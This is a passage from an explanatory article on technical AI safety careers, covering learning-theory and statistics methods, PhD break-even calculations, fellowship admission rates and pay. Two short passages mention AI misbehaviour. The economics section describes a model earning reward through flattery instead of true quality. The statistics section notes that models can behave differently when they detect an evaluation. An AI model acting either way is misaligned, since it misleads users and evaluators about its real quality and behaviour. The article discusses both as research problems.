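An invented example shows the trade-off between the two parts. One solution has a loss of 0.50 and *λ* = 30, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.51 and *λ* = 10. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 707 and 579, so Bayesian learning favors the simpler solution. After 100,000 examples they are about 50,345 and 51,115, so it favors the more accurate one. The switch happens at around 20,000 examples. Researchers in this tradition hope to understand training as a series of such transitions, in which a network suddenly gains a new ability. But developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning, which is what the theorem covers, so applying it to them is partly an analogy.

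Geometrically, *λ* measures how fast the set of good solutions shrinks as the maximum allowed loss falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) consider the volume *V*(*ε*) of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within *ε* of the minimum in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. In the simplest cases, *V*(*ε*) is proportional to *ε*^*λ*. For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the good settings form a disc of area π*ε*, so halving *ε* halves the area and *λ* = 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, *λ* is only 1/4, and halving *ε* removes just 16% of the area. A model with *d* weights has *λ* = *d*/2 if the data fix all of them, and a lower *λ* if the data leave some free to vary.

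Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate *λ* by shaking the network. Starting from the trained weights *w**, they take many small random steps, with one force pulling towards lower loss and another back towards *w**. They then compute

*λ̂* = *nβ* × (average loss along the way − loss at *w**), with *β* = 1/log *n*.

Physicists can check this formula with the equipartition theorem, under which each direction where energy rises quadratically holds an average energy of half the temperature. The temperature here is 1/(*nβ*), so *d* such directions raise the loss by *d*/(2*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives the correct value, *d*/2. In tests on an image classifier, a higher learning rate or smaller batches of training data lowered the estimate and improved accuracy on new images, even though the training loss fell to almost zero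 in most cases. This is useful evidence that the estimate captures something the training loss misses.

Later evidence is more mixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, asked whether this geometry can show where and when a skill forms inside a language model. They studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a small research model with 154 saved stages of training. They disabled parts of the model and observed how its predictions changed to find which parts do the matching, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at every stage.

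A simple measure of curvature (how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights) changed with the component's importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 between successive stages. But this largely reflected a trend across the whole model, which makes the measure less useful for finding a particular mechanism. A measure closer to *λ* was more specific to each component, but it didn't track the growth of a component that had already joined the circuit. Ji and colleagues found a problem with the standard way of estimating *λ* at this scale. Its random steps moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a force strong enough to prevent that, the estimate reflected only the researchers' prior assumption about how far weights may move.

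These findings weaken the hope of using *λ* as an early warning of new abilities in training, though they don't refute the theory. Researchers have applied the theory's methods to models of up to 9 billion parameters, but these studies don't show anyone using them to make a deployed model safer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) places this work among several attempts to build a theory of how networks learn, and describes the training of large models today as more alchemy than science.

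Adam Shai and colleagues tested another idea from physics, about what a network keeps track of, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). For example, a machine with two hidden modes might print H 90% of the time in mode A and 50% of the time in mode B. An observer who starts undecided and sees an H should raise the probability of mode A to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the machine has a 10% chance of switching modes before it prints again, the observer should then lower this to 61%. The best possible predictor repeats this update after each symbol.

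Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of a machine with three hidden states. An observer's beliefs about which state the machine is in are three probabilities that add up to 1, so each set of beliefs can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For the machine they chose, all the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. When they fitted a linear map from the network's internal activations to the correct beliefs, the fractal appeared in the map's output. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, yet its activations contained the information an ideal observer would keep about the machine. For English text, nobody knows the hidden machine, so there are no correct beliefs to compare the activations with. This is a promising way to think about what models represent, but a result on a small network doesn't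 show how to make a large one safe.

Physicists probably find the mathematics of these projects easier than the experimental habits. They tend to lack experience with the simpler measurements that a new one has to outperform, and with real training runs, where an elegant quantity can depend on the sampler's settings.

### Statistics

Statisticians know how to estimate how much a result might have differed by chance. Alignment researchers often compare models by their scores on a set of questions, and it is easy to read too much into small differences. If a model answers 70% of 200 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of questions, is about √2 times as large, or 4.6 points. A gap of 4 points is therefore smaller than its standard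 error and may well be noise. Each model would have to answer about 1,050 questions for that gap to be twice its standard error.

A better design, at no extra cost, is to give both models the same 200 questions. Suppose the better model alone is right on 10 and the worse one alone is right on 2. The gap is still 4 points, but only those 12 questions distinguish the models, and the standard error falls to about 1.7 points. If those counts are instead 20 and 12, the gap is again 4 points but the standard error is 2.8, so the evidence is much weaker. Reporting only the two percentages leaves out this difference.

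Grouped questions have the opposite effect. If the 200 questions cover 40 passages, with five questions on each, a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers on the same passage, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.6 points, and the 200 questions give about as much precision as 67 independent ones.

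Testing also has limited power to rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300 failures a day if the model were used a million times daily. Sampling can even estimate a small probability *p* less accurately than guessing zero. With *N* samples, the expected squared error is about *p*/*N*, while guessing zero gives *p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. Wu and colleagues make the same comparison, which is the statistical reason ARC is interested in methods that don't sample.

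Statistics also has a clear place in models that people already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have to turn people's choices between answers into numerical rewards. They commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards for the two answers. If *r*_A is 1 higher than *r*_B, people are expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers fit a second network to reproduce people's choices, then train the chat model to earn high rewards from it. Companies use this kind of training to make their models less likely to give harmful answers. The case that it has made deployed models safer is therefore stronger than for anything in the two previous subjects, but it applies only to harms that raters can recognise.

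It is harder to show that error bars have made a model safer. Error bars can stop a company from mistaking noise for improvement, but they can't show that a test measures the right thing. Better sampling of the same prompts won't fix this problem, so a statistician new to the field has to learn how models can fail outside the test, for example by behaving differently when a prompt reveals that an evaluation is under way.

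### Neuroscience, economics and software engineering

A signal inside a brain may carry information that the brain doesn't use. Neuroscientists have long dealt with this problem, and interpretability researchers now face it in neural networks. A probe, like the function in the latent-knowledge experiment, can show that a network's activations contain a quantity such as the current depth of nested brackets. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to remove it and see if the predictions change, much as neuroscientists study the effects of lesions. Ji and colleagues used both methods, and they point out that removing one component at a time can miss a job that several components share, because a backup may take over.

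Neuroscientists new to the field can access every "neuron" and repeat any experiment exactly, but they usually need to learn machine learning engineering. They also have to be careful about what they infer from their findings, because a researcher can understand a mechanism fairly well without having aligned the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, argues that interpretability methods help check and control behaviour but do not directly address what behaviour to aim for, and that more than one explanation may fit the same behaviour.

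Economists study what happens when one party rewards another for something it can only partly observe. Suppose raters reward an answer according to its apparent quality, which is its true quality plus the effect of flattery. If the same effort can raise true quality by one unit or the effect of flattery by two, the reward is highest when all the effort goes into flattery. Economists would look for a measure that flattery can't affect, or make the reward depend less on the measure they have. Winer describes a similar problem in alignment, which is how to reward an AI for making the world better in the user's eventual judgement and not for influencing the user to judge it favourably. He considers this a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to deal with.

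The economic model does not transfer completely, however, because a worker already has goals when an employer offers a wage, while training changes the system that receives the reward. An economist who assumes that the trained model will seek reward has assumed part of what alignment researchers are trying to find out. Economic reasoning helps identify bad incentives in a training scheme, but determining what the scheme produces still requires an experiment.

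Software engineers have a more direct effect, because someone has to build and run nearly everything in this field. The bracket study measured 144 components at 154 stages, which required over 22,000 separate measurements. ARC's algorithm needs less arithmetic than sampling but often takes longer to run, because the team made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. An engineer might fix that without proving any theorems. Engineers also build the systems that collect people's ratings and train chat models on them, so they can claim much of the credit for whatever safety those systems have added. Newcomers from ordinary software jobs may have to get used to code that can run perfectly and still give a misleading result because the experiment lacked a proper comparison.

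### Does a person's subject predict what they contribute?

People from all these subjects have done useful work, but that doesn't prove that their training was the reason. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* gives the backgrounds of two ARC researchers, and both are theoretical, as expected. Victor Lecomte has a PhD from Stanford, where he studied computational complexity, and Winer comes from statistical physics. But ARC mostly hires people with strong theoretical training, so we can't tell from its staff how well people without that training would do the same work.

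Nobody seems to have published field-wide data connecting researchers' degrees with the quality of their later work. A list of the degrees in each MATS cohort would not be enough, because it would not show whose work was best. If physicists made up 20% of a cohort and wrote 20% of its best papers, a physics degree would not predict better work within that cohort. If they wrote a larger share, that would suggest that physicists do better, but not that studying physics was the reason.

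Selection can also hide a real effect of training. If a fellowship admits people whose combined mathematics and programming scores reach a certain total, anyone admitted with weak mathematics must be a strong programmer. Among the fellows, mathematics may then appear useless or even harmful, although it would predict success among all applicants. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because able people improve quickly in many settings. A fellowship could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed admission, or by comparing people with similar test results but different degrees.

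In an interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and has a physics PhD, leans towards selection as the explanation for the success of MATS alumni. He calls them "overdetermined to be great researchers", and says that apart from this, many succeed because they get references from leading researchers. Neither reason depends on what they studied. His own PhD seems to have been useful as a credential, since he thinks it helped a lot when funders didn't yet know MATS. He now runs a research programme, which he says suits him better than doing research because it involves more contact with people. A survey could correctly count him as a physicist who succeeded in AI safety, but that would be weak evidence that physics helps with research.

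The test that 80,000 Hours suggests for theoretical research also concerns ability more than knowledge. It is whether a person could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one as an undergraduate. In 2023, ARC was open to hiring people with no research background, and looked for creativity and broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, among other things. 80,000 Hours has also seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. These cases overrepresent people who succeeded, but if a year can be enough, much of what these people brought was probably general ability and good working habits.

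Training clearly matters for some projects, though. Even a very able person can't work out the errors of a cumulant calculation without a lot of mathematics. For most empirical work, it seems more likely that a quantitative degree mainly identifies people who can learn quickly, and its subject matters less. This is a guess from weak evidence, and a good study of rejected applicants could overturn it.

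### How much mathematics do most jobs need?

80,000 Hours recommends a quantitative degree but says that learning the mathematics is generally "much less important than programming and basic, practical ML". The mathematics used in deep learning is mostly calculus and linear algebra, and statistics can help. 80,000 Hours also reports that a hiring manager at Anthropic would give an immediate interview to anyone able to add a complicated feature to a leading machine-learning library, or repair a serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

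The job numbers support this view. McAleese's 2025 count put about 13 of some 600 technical staff in the categories closest to pure theory. Studies like the insecure-code experiment need good data, careful comparisons and a working training run, all of which a researcher can manage with undergraduate mathematics. People who know advanced mathematics may also be tempted to choose questions that suit the tools they enjoy using, although this is hard to measure.

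ARC's own algorithm is the best evidence that mathematical training is useful. Wu and colleagues made two adjustments to it because their theoretical analysis of the errors showed that a simpler version would fail. When they removed both, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider, as the analysis had predicted, and the algorithm no longer performed as well as sampling in wide networks. The team might have found the same corrections by trial and error, but with the theory they knew where to look. Christiano's career is another reason not to dismiss theoretical training. He studied mathematics and theoretical computer science, and was the first author of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which helped establish the method that companies now use to train chat models.

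These examples justify some theoretical work, but such work isn't the best preparation for most jobs. A mathematician or physicist who can't yet program well should usually learn to train and test models before studying another branch of mathematics. The exception is someone with unusual theoretical ability who is willing to compete for very few posts and to work on methods that may never apply to a real model.

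## How do people get in, and do they need a PhD?

People usually learn to train and test models during a PhD, in an engineering job, on a fellowship, or on their own, and many combine these routes. Of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 48% were still studying for a degree and 10% already had a PhD, according to MATS.

### The four routes

80,000 Hours thinks that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Producing those papers may take a year or two as a research assistant, and the PhD then takes four to six years. The topic matters a great deal, because a student whose thesis bears on AI safety can do useful research from the start. For theorists, 80,000 Hours suggests probability theory as applied to AI, or theoretical computer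 science with a supervisor who publishes at the conferences COLT or FOCS.

On the engineering route, people become good software engineers at a large technology company or a promising start-up, move into machine-learning engineering, and then apply to a safety team. Those who later want to lead research can work their way up from a contributor's job.

In a fellowship, a newcomer spends a few months on research under an experienced mentor. For the winter 2027 cohort of MATS, one such fellowship, applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers go out by mid-November, and the programme runs from 19 January to 10 April, ending seven months after the deadline. Fellows can then ask for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants to more than 80% of those who apply. An extension brings the total to between 13 and 19 months.

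Some people take a course first. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. People who can't leave a job or a degree can take the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time, 14-week programme that TARA describes in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*.

Independent study costs the least, but 80,000 Hours says many people find it fairly tough because they have so little structure and mentorship. A beginner learns Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, builds a small network, and then tries to reproduce published papers and puts the code online. 80,000 Hours advises getting feedback on the choice of papers before spending more than about 100 hours on them. For theory, it suggests reading about one topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spending the same amount of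 time trying to come up with new ideas about it. Independent study probably works best as preparation for the other routes, since it gives an employer or a mentor something to look at.

### Four starting points

How long this takes depends mostly on what a person can already do. The times below are rough estimates based on how long each step takes, and they assume a person succeeds at the first or second attempt, which most applicants don't.

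Someone with a PhD in mathematics who is good enough to compete for theory jobs can apply immediately, though it's better to spend a few weeks working on an open alignment problem first. If they want to do experiments and can't program well, they might need three to six months of practice, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship. That route takes 12 to 18 months to lead to a first permanent job.

A physics postdoc already knows how to plan research and write it up, but may not get full credit for those skills. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 admissions, gives the scoring formula for empirical research. Research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was adjacent to the mentors' work and by 0.6 if it was distant.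 A physicist who scored 4 on everything would have a total of 3.2 with distant experience, 3.7 with adjacent experience and 4 with directly relevant experience. A higher mathematics score could not make up the difference, because mathematics counted for a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total.

So the postdoc should probably do one small alignment project before applying. A 300-hour replication would take 30 weeks at ten hours a week alongside the existing contract, and a fellowship would bring the total to about 14 months. Anthropic says that successful fellows in its own program have come from physics and mathematics. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, from the research fellowship ERA, lists a technical fellow who combines theoretical physics with ten years of investigative journalism.

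80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical contributor roles now, even without a machine-learning background. This may be a little optimistic. When yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the field for MATS in 2024, they concluded that people hired from outside to run experiments can need six months or more of training. They also warned that many developers risk "drowning" in AI companies' huge codebases. A strong engineer should apply immediately and expect the move to take up to a year. Someone with a family or a mortgage might do TARA in the evenings first.

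The final-year undergraduate has the most options, and these vary the most in how long they take to lead to a job. A fellowship could lead to one about a year after graduation. Working in engineering for two or three years before moving into alignment would take perhaps three or four years in all. The PhD route takes four to eight, depending on whether the student has to work as a research assistant first. A student can apply for all three in the same autumn. For a student with several offers, one advantage of a fellowship is that they can find out within a few months whether they like research, which may take years in a PhD.

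### Do the published hiring tests still work?

Employers have published a few rules of thumb for judging whether to apply. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview a research engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours (300 hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work). The Anthropic manager mentioned above wanted candidates who could add a complex new feature or fix a serious bug in a major library within a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center looked for people who had thought a lot about alignment and had experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts. 80,000 Hours still lists all these tests, but they date from 2023 or earlier, before AI systems could write most of the code.

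Reproducing a paper involves writing the code, filling in details missing from the paper, running the training, and finding out why the results differ from the published ones. An AI assistant can now write nearly all of the code and do much of the rest, so finishing within a few hundred hours is much weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. An employer can still learn from how the candidate dealt with a discrepancy. If the paper reports 78% accuracy and the first attempt gives 71%, a candidate who can say which explanations they considered, and which run ruled out each one, has shown judgement that an assistant can't easily supply. The bug-fix test has the same problem, though the maintainers of a major library at least check the fix before they accept it.

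Even without AI assistance, coding skill may have been a poor guide to research performance. In a review of its own admissions, also unsigned, MATS (2026) looked at scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test. The scores predicted admission fairly well, with admitted applicants outscoring rejected ones in 70 to 78% of pairs. But among the people who got in, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work in three cohorts. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

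As with mathematics, selection may be hiding a real effect, because mentors rated only people who had got in. The results therefore don't mean that someone who can't program would do well. MATS still uses coding tests. Empirical applicants for winter 2027 who get far enough take a coding assessment of three to five hours, and everyone takes a 20-minute test of reasoning with numbers, probabilities and shapes.

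MATS now also assesses research taste. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 empirical applicants who took such a test in summer 2026 with 398 who didn't. Mentors put 26% of the first group on their lists of people they would accept, and 11% of the second. Much of that gap may reflect who chose to take the test, because the takers already had better applications. But test scores predicted the mentors' choices about as well as the main application score did, even though the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). The test therefore seems to measure something that the rest of the application doesn't.

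A newcomer can still use the old tests to decide what to practise. They shouldn't expect an interview just because they have passed one.

### The case for and against a PhD

The best argument for a PhD is that the vast majority of research leads have one. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda, and calls a PhD "practically the default" for people who want to lead. Professors need one, and in practice academic theorists do too. A PhD also helps applicants convince employers who don't know their work.

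The number of leads with PhDs doesn't show how much the PhD helped them. Most of today's leads started their careers when there were few other ways to get research training, and people who get into good programmes might have become leads anyway. There are now some alternatives. 80,000 Hours says that contributors can become leads without a PhD, and that the boundary between the two roles is blurring at some large companies. In 2026, MATS announced a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue ambitious agendas of their own. If it works, it will offer the most valuable part of a PhD in less than half the time, but it is too new to have a track record.

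The case against a PhD is that it takes four to six years and most jobs don't require one. Anthropic says that its fellows don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. 80,000 Hours adds that many people find PhDs isolating and frustrating, and that how much students learn depends heavily on their supervisor, whose quality is hard to judge in advance. It recommends asking the supervisor's current and former students frank questions.

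MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. No application feature, including level of education, was a consistently strong predictor of mentors' ratings. All the features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts. This is weak evidence against the value of a PhD, because the fellows had already been selected, and that selection could hide any advantage a PhD gave. The ratings also cover a few months of work under a mentor, usually within the mentor's agenda, while a PhD is supposed to teach people to work without a mentor.

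Competition may push in the other direction. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26. The share has shrunk, as the accompanying summary states, only if one includes summer 2026, and the percentages for that cohort add up to just 75%. Applicants without a PhD probably compete with more PhD holders than they did two years ago.

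### A break-even calculation

Suppose an employee produces one unit of useful research a year, while someone doing a PhD produces half a unit a year for five years and 1.5 units a year afterwards. The PhD student is 2.5 units behind at graduation, then gains half a unit a year on the employee and catches up ten years after starting the PhD. If the student produces 0.8 units a year during the PhD instead, the gap at graduation is only one unit, and they catch up seven years after starting.

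In general, for a PhD of *D* years with yearly output *a* during it and *b* after it, the break-even point is

*D* + *D*(1 − *a*)/(*b* − 1) years.

The table gives the result for a five-year PhD.

| Yearly output after the PhD | Half output during the PhD | 0.8 during the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6.25 years | 5.5 years |

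Nobody knows the right value of *b*, and it surely varies from person to person. The calculation also favors the PhD by assuming that the employee never improves. If five years of experience raise the employee's output to 1.25, a graduate who produces 1.5 produces only 0.25 more per year than the employee, and the break-even point moves from 10 years to 15.

The left-hand column describes a student whose thesis is only loosely connected to safety, and the right-hand column describes one who works on a relevant problem under a good supervisor. When the benefit after the PhD is small, the choice of topic and supervisor changes the answer by many years. A student can influence that choice before accepting an offer, whereas *b* is mostly a guess.

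### Do timelines matter?

80,000 Hours claims that whether someone should do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines", meaning estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. It argues that how well a person suits a path matters more than a delay, that nobody can predict that date with any confidence, and that students can do useful work during a PhD and drop out if the evidence changes.

The claim was easier to defend with the review's dates. According to the review, transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and breaks even after ten years would do so in 2037, before that decade ends. But in January 2026, 80,000 Hours said that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. If research done after autumn 2035 came too late to matter, the same student would have only eight years. The PhD would then yield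 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7 units, against 8 for the job. With a relevant thesis it would yield 8.5, still slightly more than the job. If the cut-off came in 2032, the PhD would take up all the available time and yield 2.5 units, against 5 for the job.

Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive favors doing a PhD, as 80,000 Hours says. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in 5, 10 or 20 years, and that a researcher produces one unit of work a year in a job, or half a unit a year during a five-year PhD and 1.5 a year afterwards. The PhD then yields 2.5, 10 or 25 units, an average of 12.5, while the job yields 5, 10 or 20, an average of 11.7. The PhD has the higher average because it gains more in the longest case than it loses in the shortest. However, this treats a year of research as equally valuable in every case. If powerful AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem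 beforehand, so each year of work may be worth more. If a year is worth twice as much in the five-year case as in the others, the two options are equal.

Being able to drop out reduces the loss further. A student who leaves after two years has given up one unit of research, if the warning comes in time and a job is available. Whether someone who finishes makes up the loss depends on fit. A person who would be no more productive after a PhD never catches up, while one who would produce three times as much does so in a little over six years.

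So timelines matter mainly to people whose abilities don't point strongly towards or away from leading research. For them, timelines of 8 years and 20 years give opposite answers, and many undecided applicants are probably in this group. With the dates that 80,000 Hours now favours, they should usually try a job or a fellowship first, unless they have an offer from a good supervisor on a relevant topic. Forecasts of AI that does research itself might strengthen this advice, if human researchers contribute least in the years after graduation.

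### Getting into a fellowship

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Of the applicants, 1,991 passed the initial screening. MATS then used a score based on the written application to narrow the field to 804, and mentors put 189 of those on their lists. MATS used a language model for the initial screening and to grade applications against set criteria, but mentors did the final ranking.

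Theory was no easier to enter than experimental work. Of the 687 people who selected the theory track, 36 (5.2%) got an offer, compared with 107 of 1,683 (6.4%) for the empirical track. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone on to do experiments. MATS says it welcomes mathematicians and physicists without machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential.

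MATS was much easier to get into when it was new. In the LessWrong discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a MATS staff member gave an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022. By summer 2025, the rate had fallen to 4.3% of those who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 5.7% rate for 2026 is probably more comparable to the 7% figure, which would mean that admission has become a little harder again.

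The odds are often worse elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) says that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, making them more selective than Ivy League universities. The rates come from its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. The comparison somewhat overstates how selective the fellowships are, because one person can apply to a dozen of them in a few weeks, and each extra application lowers a program's acceptance rate without adding a person to the pool. A commenter on the forum post *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that rates have been roughly constant for about two years because the number of places has grown along with the interest.

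An applicant with a 5% chance at each of five programmes would have a 23% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95⁵) if the decisions were independent. With a 3% chance at each, it would be 14%. The decisions aren't really independent, since the applicant sends much the same CV to all five, so a strong applicant has better odds than this and a weak one has worse.

Applying takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application without getting an offer: 4 on the general application, 13 on questions from particular mentors, 2 on the programming test and 3 on a work test. yeedrag recommends putting effort into the general application, because other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

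Rejection is weak evidence of a person's ability. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Reapplying is normal. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. MATS found that they did better than first-time applicants, mostly because a larger share of them got through the early stages. They may have improved, or the people who came close the first time may have been more willing to reapply.

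Several other fellowships don't give an admission rate. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's programme since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on empirical projects that Anthropic's researchers suggest, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation's Astra fellowship pairs fellows with senior mentors and runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI's programme covers almost the same months. Its fellows get mentoring and credits for OpenAI's models but no access to internal systems, according to *Safety Fellowship*, a notice on the website effectivealtruism.org.

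*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical fellowships in 2026, close to the estimate of 2,000 from the people who run Kairos and Constellation. Its range probably counts some people twice, because ARENA alumni, for example, often go on to MATS or similar programmes. Even so, the fellowships may produce more graduates in a year than the 900 to 1,200 people who probably worked in technical AI safety in late 2025. Employers turn many fellows away, mainly because they want people who need little supervision.

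### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS used to say that 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 were working in AI safety. It now says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 are. The second group adds the 2025 participants, so the drop may mean that jobs have become harder to find, or only that the latest alumni have had less time to find one. In both groups, about 10% have co-founded an AI safety organisation or start-up.

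Other programmes report similar successes. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company full-time, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. ARENA's results look much worse, but it measures them on the last day of a course that lasts about a month. At the end of its eighth round, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs. At the end of the seventh, four were in recruitment processes, and another 24 were applying for full-time jobs or planning to.

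Figures from outside the programmes are no more reliable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* interprets an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships as suggesting that, again, about 80% stayed in the field. That analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found the alumni on LinkedIn, extracted the data quickly with AI tools, and advises readers to treat the results as a rough indication. People who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn are probably more likely to have stayed in the field. If those people were half of all alumni, and only 50% of the others had stayed, the true figure would be 65%.

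A larger problem is that none of these numbers measures the fellowship's effect. Suppose 80 out of 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 30, but if 75 would have, it added only 5. The people who get into MATS are unusually capable and already want to work in the field, so the second case is not absurd. When the research phase lasted ten weeks, yams and colleagues wrote that it was more reliable for MATS to choose applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

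MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done otherwise, and let them give more than one answer. Among them, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. This suggests that the programme drew some people away from other work and gave mentors to some who were already committed to alignment. But the question covered only that winter, and a person who would have spent it at a technology company might still have moved into safety a year later. For such people, the programme made the move happen sooner, which is a smaller benefit than bringing in someone who would never have joined the field.

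In a late 2025 survey, 123 alumni responded about how MATS had helped them: 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common of these answers, but the other three, which are about being known and trusted, were mentioned 75 times in total. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The difference between these kinds of help matters for the field because a fellowship that mainly helps its alumni win jobs that other good candidates would have taken benefits those alumni much more than it benefits AI safety.

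MATS could make a better estimate using its summer 2026 waiting list of 63 people, each of whom at least one mentor was willing to take. In two or three years, it could compare those who never got a place with the 126 people who received offers. If 80% of the 126 and 60% of the 63 were then working in the field, the 20-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error of about 7 points. A 10-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect one. The comparison would still slightly overstate the benefit of MATS, because mentors ranked the people with offers higher. It might also understate the benefit of fellowships in general, since many people on the waiting list will find a place in another one.

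### Pay

80,000 Hours says that companies, including small start-ups, pay safety researchers wages competitive with the technology industry around San Francisco, and that nonprofits also pay competitively to attract the best people. Universities probably pay less than either. The only salary 80,000 Hours gives is $222,000 a year, the 2020 median for all software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area is an expensive region, but 80,000 Hours suspects that the figure is too low for AI jobs.

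Within nonprofits, pay also depends on the type of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that technical positions typically pay better than fieldbuilding, and that founders and leaders of organisations often get no more reward than technical researchers.

The MATS fellowship pays a stipend of $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals and travel, and $7,680 a month during the extension. Astra pays $8,400 a month, according to Constellation. Over a full year, these stipends would come to about $77,000, $92,000 and $101,000. That may well be a raise for a recent graduate or a postdoc. An engineer on the 2020 median salary who did the three months at MATS and a twelve-month extension would receive about $111,000 in stipends, compared with $277,500 in salary over those fifteen months. The difference is about $166,000, before accounting for tax and free housing.

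Current job adverts are a better source of salary figures for permanent jobs than the career guides. California requires employers with 15 or more staff to state a pay range in job adverts, and British government departments normally do the same.

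## What does it mean to say that talent, not money, is the bottleneck?

An employer who can't find enough people can offer higher pay, so it isn't obvious how to tell a shortage of people from a shortage of money. It helps to begin with a case in which pay makes no difference. Suppose that every researcher costs $300,000 a year, that no offer would bring in anyone new, and that only a researcher can do a researcher's job. The number of researchers at work is then

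the smaller of *N* and *B* ÷ $300,000,

where *N* is the number of suitable researchers and *B* is the yearly budget. A budget of $300 million could pay 1,000 people. If only 600 suitable ones exist, the field employs them all for $180 million and has $120 million left. More money adds nothing, while one more researcher adds a full year of research. If there are 1,200, the money runs out with 200 of them still looking for work. One more researcher now adds nothing, and another $300,000 adds a full year of research.

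An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it, with everything else unchanged, would raise output. People are the binding constraint in the first case and money is in the second. At exactly 1,000 researchers, the field needs more of both to raise output. In this model, unspent money and unemployed suitable researchers cannot exist at the same time, although people in the field often report both.

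### When money can replace people

A team that can't hire can still buy computing power or pay assistants to take over routine work, so talent and money both help, and the question is which helps more. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker who has it would bring much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. This compares spending the salary on that person with spending it on the next best thing.

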